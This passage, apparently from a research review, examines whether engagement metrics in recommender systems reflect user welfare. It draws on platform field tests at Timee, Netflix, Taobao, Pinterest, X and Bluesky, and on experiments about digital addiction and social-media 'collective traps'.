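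The simulated gain of 12.4 percentage points is probably larger than the gain on a real platform would be, because simulated workers find jobs only through their saved templates. Real workers can also get around bad recommendations by searching for shifts directly.

### The field test

From 12 January to 11 February 2026, Timee used TEC for everyone in Aomori prefecture and kept the greedy system in neighbouring Iwate. The researchers had chosen at random which prefecture would get TEC. Few people commute between the two, so a change in one should hardly affect the other. The estimates compare the change in each outcome in Aomori with the change in Iwate, using 2 to 11 January as the baseline. The intervals below are 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

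| Daily outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | +9.0 | 4.4 | 0.5 to 17.6 |
| Templates saved | −40.5 | 52.0 | −142 to 61 |
| Workers shown each recommended template | +0.57 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Subscribers per recommended template | −0.08 | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.03 |
| Share of posted places filled | −0.002 | 0.007 | −0.016 to 0.012 |

Matches increased by about nine a day, although the data are also compatible with an increase of less than one. Timee keeps the usual number of matches confidential, so the percentage gain is unknown. Saves, subscribers and the share of places filled showed no clear change.

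The first and last rows are hard to reconcile. Each prefecture had just under 10,000 job slots over the 41 days of data, or about 240 a day. If each slot was for one worker and the number of slots did not change, nine more matches a day would raise the share filled by nearly four percentage points, far above the top of the interval. Firms in Aomori may have posted more slots, or recommendations may have led workers to jobs they would otherwise have found by searching. In the second case, the gain in employment would be smaller than the gain in matches.

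Sekiya and colleagues offer a different explanation for the null results. The share filled was already 84–85%, which left little room for improvement, and new recommendations take time to change workers' lists. In a further simulation of the switch to TEC, only about 60% of the eventual gain in job-finding had appeared after 25 rounds, and about 85% after 75. But a simulated round does not correspond exactly to a day, and the same simulation predicted a sharp fall in saves that the field test did not detect.

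Data on individual recommendations suggest why saves held up. The chance that a worker saved a recommended template rose by 0.5 percentage points, even though the old system was built to maximise this chance. TEC showed workers the same templates less often, and each earlier day a worker had seen a template lowered the chance of a save by 1.1 points. Saved templates were also 0.1 points more likely to lead to a match. The greedy system may therefore have done worse even by its own measure, because it did not account for workers tiring of repeated suggestions.

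The main limit on all these results is that there was only one treated and one control prefecture. If a large employer in Aomori needed more staff that month, the extra matches would appear in the estimates as an effect of TEC. The standard errors allow for similar outcomes from one day to the next, but not for a local event like this. With only two possible assignments, a test based only on the random draw cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Sekiya and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as evidence about this one rollout. Repeating it in more prefectures would add far more certainty than extending it in Aomori.

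### Predicting the long run from early signals

Most platforms cannot wait months for every decision, so they predict the long-term result from early data. A *surrogate index* is such a prediction. Let $Y$ be the long-term outcome, $S$ the early signals and $X$ what the platform knows about the user. The platform estimates from past data

$$h(s,x)=\mathbf{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

and then compares the average of $h$ in the test group with its average in the control group.

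Suppose a streaming service finds that each extra active day in the first two weeks is associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of still subscribing after six months. If a new design adds half an active day, the index predicts a 2-percentage-point increase in six-month retention.

The key assumption is that the early signals capture the design's whole effect on later subscriptions. It fails if the design adds active days by sending reminders that gradually annoy people. In that case, the index still predicts a gain of 2 points, but subscriptions may fall. The link between active days and subscriptions must also be causal, which it is not if people with more free time are both more active and more likely to subscribe. The link must also be the same for the new design as in the past data.

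Many workshop participants doubted that these assumptions hold on their platforms. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where estimates from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Permanent changes are also difficult because a new algorithm keeps affecting users after the early signals are recorded. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for this case that bases the prediction on the treatment as well as on early signals and user attributes.

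A platform can instead learn the link between early and late results from past experiments, which removes the confounding between users but introduces correlated noise. If the test group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its early and late results will look good. Early and late results can therefore be strongly correlated across experiments even when none of the changes had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment in two at random and relate the early results in one half to the late results in the other.

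The best evidence in favour of early signals comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict effects on day 63 across 1,098 test arms. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the later measurements about 95% of the time, but overall agreement can be high simply because most changes have no clear effect under either method. Among changes that Netflix would have launched based on the later data, the predictions identified only 79% in one comparison and 65% in another. Nine weeks is also a short time in which to observe how viewing habits change the film catalogue.

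A surrogate that was accurate in past experiments can still fail once teams start to optimize for it, an instance of Goodhart's law. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending every user a notification on day 7, without giving them a better reason to stay.

### Long-term rewards at Netflix, Taobao and Pinterest

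Three papers from 2026 go a step further and build predictions of long-term value into the recommender's reward.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranking system built on a large language model, which scores the whole catalogue from a description of the member's viewing history. Each training example counts for more if the member's action tends to precede good long-term outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Other weights balance films, games and live events to suit the business. In a four-week test on about 10% of traffic, the system raised Netflix's core metric by 0.006%, which was statistically significant. But the old and new systems also differed in architecture, data and inputs, so the test does not isolate the effect of weighting examples by long-term outcomes.

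The shopping platform Taobao tried to address the weakness that a good predictor may be a bad target. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, combine 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of an expensive purchase, into one score for each product. They choose the weights to maximise the estimated *effect* of raising the score on a user's spending over four days:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\mathbf{E}\big[Y(1.05\,P)-Y(P)\big]}{\mathbf{E}\big[Y(P)\big]}.$$

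Here $P$ is the user's average score over a fixed number of products shown, and $Y(P)$ is the user's predicted spending at that average. By this measure, raising the score by 5% would increase spending by 5.3%, compared with 2.2% for a score chosen only because it correlates with high spending. These figures come from a model of past behaviour and, according to the paper, could reflect unmeasured differences between users.

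The live test's results were more modest but more convincing. Over 41 days, the new score raised sales by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12% compared with the usual score based on expected sales. Both scores were used within the same larger ranking formula. This supports choosing a proxy based on its effects, though the test was too short to show long-run effects, and higher spending doesn't necessarily mean customers are better off.

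Pinterest, where people browse and save images, looked for early signs that an occasional user would become a regular one. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* starts with users who were active on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. When the team compared users' activity with their own past levels, clicks and light browsing across many topics seemed to predict this change. After the team also adjusted for how many images each user had seen, both were associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saving images and exploring related ones in depth were still associated with a higher chance.

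Pinterest built three rewards from these findings: one for sessions that lead to further saves or downloads, one for engagement with a new interest, and one that penalizes images people close almost as soon as they open them. Each raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action, by 0.10% to 0.48% depending on the reward and the type of user. The tests used 1.5% of traffic and mostly lasted three to four weeks.

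The first version of the penalty applied to any image that a user closed within a second. Results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active and less likely to return. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. Pinterest found that even a half-second view could be a sign of interest from less regular users, so it lowered their limit to 0.5 seconds. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both regular and less regular users.

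All three companies tested their systems on a fraction of their traffic with a shared catalogue, for about six weeks at most. If the new rewards also change what sellers offer or which images people upload, these tests would mostly not detect those changes.

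## What users' reports and choices show about engagement

Netflix, Taobao and Pinterest judged their new rewards mainly by use or sales, which do not show whether people were better off. Other researchers have asked users which posts they want to see, let them limit their screen time in advance, and measured how much money they would want for leaving an app. This evidence does not depend on the platform's reward, though it has its own errors.

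### Posts that Twitter users wanted to see

In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of whether 806 American users wanted the tweets this ranking selected. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based timeline would have shown each user. The researchers used Twitter's programming interface to collect the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one (yes, no or indifferent).

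The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |

An effect of 0.06 is tiny. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement-based timeline would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological timeline about 52% of the time. For political tweets the figure would be 45%, so the algorithm did worse there than showing the latest posts. It probably did better on other subjects, since the overall difference is positive. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline, but that extra time is weak evidence of how much they preferred its tweets.

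The engagement-based timeline also showed more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers with a lower opinion of that side. It made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, so it seems to have been more emotionally intense rather than simply less pleasant.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same 20 or so tweets by the users' own answers and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection. But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the team broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a lot and users didn't see more content from their own side. Because the test chose from only about 20 tweets,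 it can't show what a platform could do with its whole catalogue.

The study captured each timeline at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. This may make the two timelines more alike than they would be if the algorithm had never existed.

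A later study measured feeds against users' values instead of their ratings. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They compared each user's algorithmic feed with their feed of followed accounts. Posts that conflicted with the user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, for instance by replying. This is weaker evidence about what users want than a direct rating, since someone may want to read posts that conflict with their values.

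### Time that users would rather not spend

People can easily say they want less of something, so economists look for choices that support the claim. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and had two randomised treatments.

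One treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them immediately. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they always did what they had planned.

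The other treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app less today reduces the desire to use it later.

Their main estimate, from an economic model that combines the two treatments, is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The model assumes that the limits remove these problems, so their direct effect is 22 minutes. Habit increases this effect, because each day's overuse raises the next day's demand. If the after-effects of the payments kept shrinking at the observed rate, from 19 minutes to 12 to about 8 and so on, they would add up to about 52 minutes, on top of the original 56.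 Each minute of direct reduction would eventually reduce use by almost another minute, so by this rough calculation 22 minutes would become about 42. The full model, which also allows for people who ignore habit or underestimate temptation, gives 48.

One objection is that people may accept such tools to please the researchers or by mistake. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who wanted limits also scored higher on other measures of addiction. They also cite an earlier, smaller experiment by Hoong that found signs of substantial self-control problems. The 31% estimate depends on other assumptions, such as linear demand, and the true share would be higher if the limits removed only part of the self-control problem. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so merely offering the tool would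 probably have had a smaller effect.

Users differ widely around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A minute of engagement is therefore much better evidence of a benefit for some users than for others.

Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. The 2026 paper estimates the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents per excess hour. That is about $20 billion a year for the whole United States, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The effects on well-being were modest too. The payments raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better,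 and the limits had no statistically significant effect. Later work also found a small effect, with five additional weeks off Facebook or Instagram improving a related index by about 0.05.

The experiment did not change what the apps recommended, so it does not show how much of the 31% is due to engagement-based ranking. Habit, notifications and messages from friends may account for much of it. But a recommender that maximises minutes counts all 48 excess minutes as a success, whatever caused them.

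### Apps that users would pay to remove

Those large estimates of benefit also assume that everybody else keeps using the app. In the standard method, people state how much money they would want for giving it up, and that amount reflects both the value of the app itself and the harm of being the only one left out.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how TikTok and Instagram affect welfare through experiments with American college students, whose answers could have real financial consequences. By the standard measure, both platforms benefited their users. Once the researchers also counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use, the overall effect was negative for both.

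According to a brief on the 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. If being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth $0 to a student, leaving alone is worth −$59 and a world in which nobody uses TikTok is worth +$28. A student who stays off while others remain is therefore $87 worse off than if nobody used it. The standard measure counts the $59 as a benefit of TikTok, even though students would not be left out if nobody used it.

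In that version, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, an article about the 2024 version, gives 60% and 46%. The estimates changed little between versions, but the versions are revisions of one project, not replications. College students also probably care more than most people about what their friends are doing online, and a few weeks without an app may feel different from a world that never had it.

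In their 2026 paper, Allcott and colleagues accept the argument and add that the two problems may reinforce each other. One person's overuse makes it harder for friends to stay away, and the friends' extra use then becomes a habit.

This weakens a test from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a growing number of users is a good sign because people decide deliberately whether to visit. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study may also decide deliberately, and correctly, that joining is better than being left out, and still be worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Measures of long-term retention would count them as satisfied, as would the models of growing platforms, which give non-users a utility of zero however many others join.

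### What happens when researchers change the feed

The studies of addiction and collective traps concern whole apps. Three recent field experiments changed only the ranking and recorded both how people used the platforms and what they reported:

- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in 2023.
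- Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady led on the social network Bluesky. It gave 2,000 users an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" one, which reduced the weight of very frequent posters and toxic posts.
- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 people. Two of them favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, either with ones that challenge stereotypes or with ones likely to interest both parties. The last added news from reliable sources.

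| Platform and length | Change | Effect on use | Effect on users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 7 weeks | Algorithmic instead of chronological feed | Self-reported engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | No significant effect on well-being |
| Bluesky, 8 weeks | Diversified instead of engagement-based feed | No significant difference in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment of the platform after the 2024 election |
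| Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 months | Five alternatives (pooled) instead of the default feed | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Slightly worse experience (−0.038 standard deviations), no effect on well-being |

The results for X in the first row come from people who had previously chosen the chronological feed. The algorithm made them more engaged but not measurably happier with their lives. But the published figures are compatible with anything from a gain in well-being of about 0.04 standard deviations to a loss of about 0.10. That range includes an effect as large as the one from paying people to cut their use by almost an hour a day. Overall well-being is probably too insensitive a measure to detect the effect of a few weeks of different ranking.

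Enjoyment of the platform responds more readily, but the two experiments that measured something like it had conflicting results. Bluesky users preferred the diversified feed to the engagement-based one after the election. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, users reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings than with the default feeds. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, which brought in posts from accounts that people didn't follow and may have pushed out posts they valued. The ranking that favoured constructive posts and demoted outrage caused no significant decline.

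The researchers designed these feeds mainly to improve political debate, which is a different goal from giving each user what they want. In that respect they had some success: the alternatives in Stray and colleagues' experiment reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. A feed can therefore be better for society and slightly worse for its users. It can also keep people on the platform longer than the default does, as four of the five alternatives appeared to do on X, so the default feed there was apparently not even the best one for time spent. (The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most social media use is on phones.)

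Ranking by users' own wishes has been tested less. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's X feeds by values that mattered to them. It first examined whether participants could tell the re-ranked feed from the ordinary one. That is a necessary step, but it doesn't show whether people are better off with the re-ranked feed.

Even six months of a different feed does not show how creators would respond to it. The participants were a tiny part of each platform's audience, so creators had no reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect that a full rollout would reduce hostility further, because creators would make more constructive posts. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot test it, for the same reason that ordinary A/B tests miss population effects.

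Changes in users' behavior and views can last, however. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed started to follow more conservative activists, and their views on current political issues became more conservative. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect in the opposite direction, apparently because they kept following the accounts they had found through it. A short test that turns an algorithm off may therefore understate the effect of first turning it on.

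### When engagement is a fair proxy

Personalisation can benefit people. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more value than showing everyone the bestsellers first, though some gained much more than others. Economists usually infer such value from choices, so the result depends on the assumption that people choose what is good for them. That assumption is more plausible for a considered purchase than for the next clip in an autoplaying feed.

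Better recommendations can also increase engagement by helping people find things that suit them. In an experiment at Netflix, better recommendations shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) separately examines how much people watched and how well the titles matched them, rather than treating this shift as proof of an improvement. Without the second measurement, it would be hard to tell whether the recommendations suited people better or led to more compulsive viewing.

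*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign that shows how ambiguous engagement can be. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform promoted clips in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the week of the campaign. The clips revealed that some users had a taste for celebrity content that the recommender had neglected, so their recommendations improved by the usual measure. But these users were also watching videos at an hour when the platform was encouraging them to sleep, and the usage data cannot show whether they regretted it.

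Asking users at the time might not show whether the engagement is good for them either. Denton and colleagues point out that a chatbot user may be pleased with an answer that saves effort even if relying on such answers gradually erodes the user's skills. Choices made in advance are better evidence. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing features that make people want to allow themselves more time in future from features that make them want to restrict it. A platform could test this by giving a new ranking to a random group and offering everyone time limits. If the group watches more and sets looser limits than other users, the extra engagement is probably welcome, but if it watches more and sets tighter limits, the ranking is probably exploiting a lack of self-control.

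Such a test would still miss people who don't recognise their own self-control problems and people who stay only because their friends do. Participants in the addiction experiment underestimated their future use by about 4% on average, so unrecognised self-control problems may be minor for most adults. Staying because of friends is harder to address, because a limit that one person sets doesn't change what everyone else does. Engagement is therefore a better guide for film services and shops, which people can enjoy whether or not their friends use them, than for social networks.
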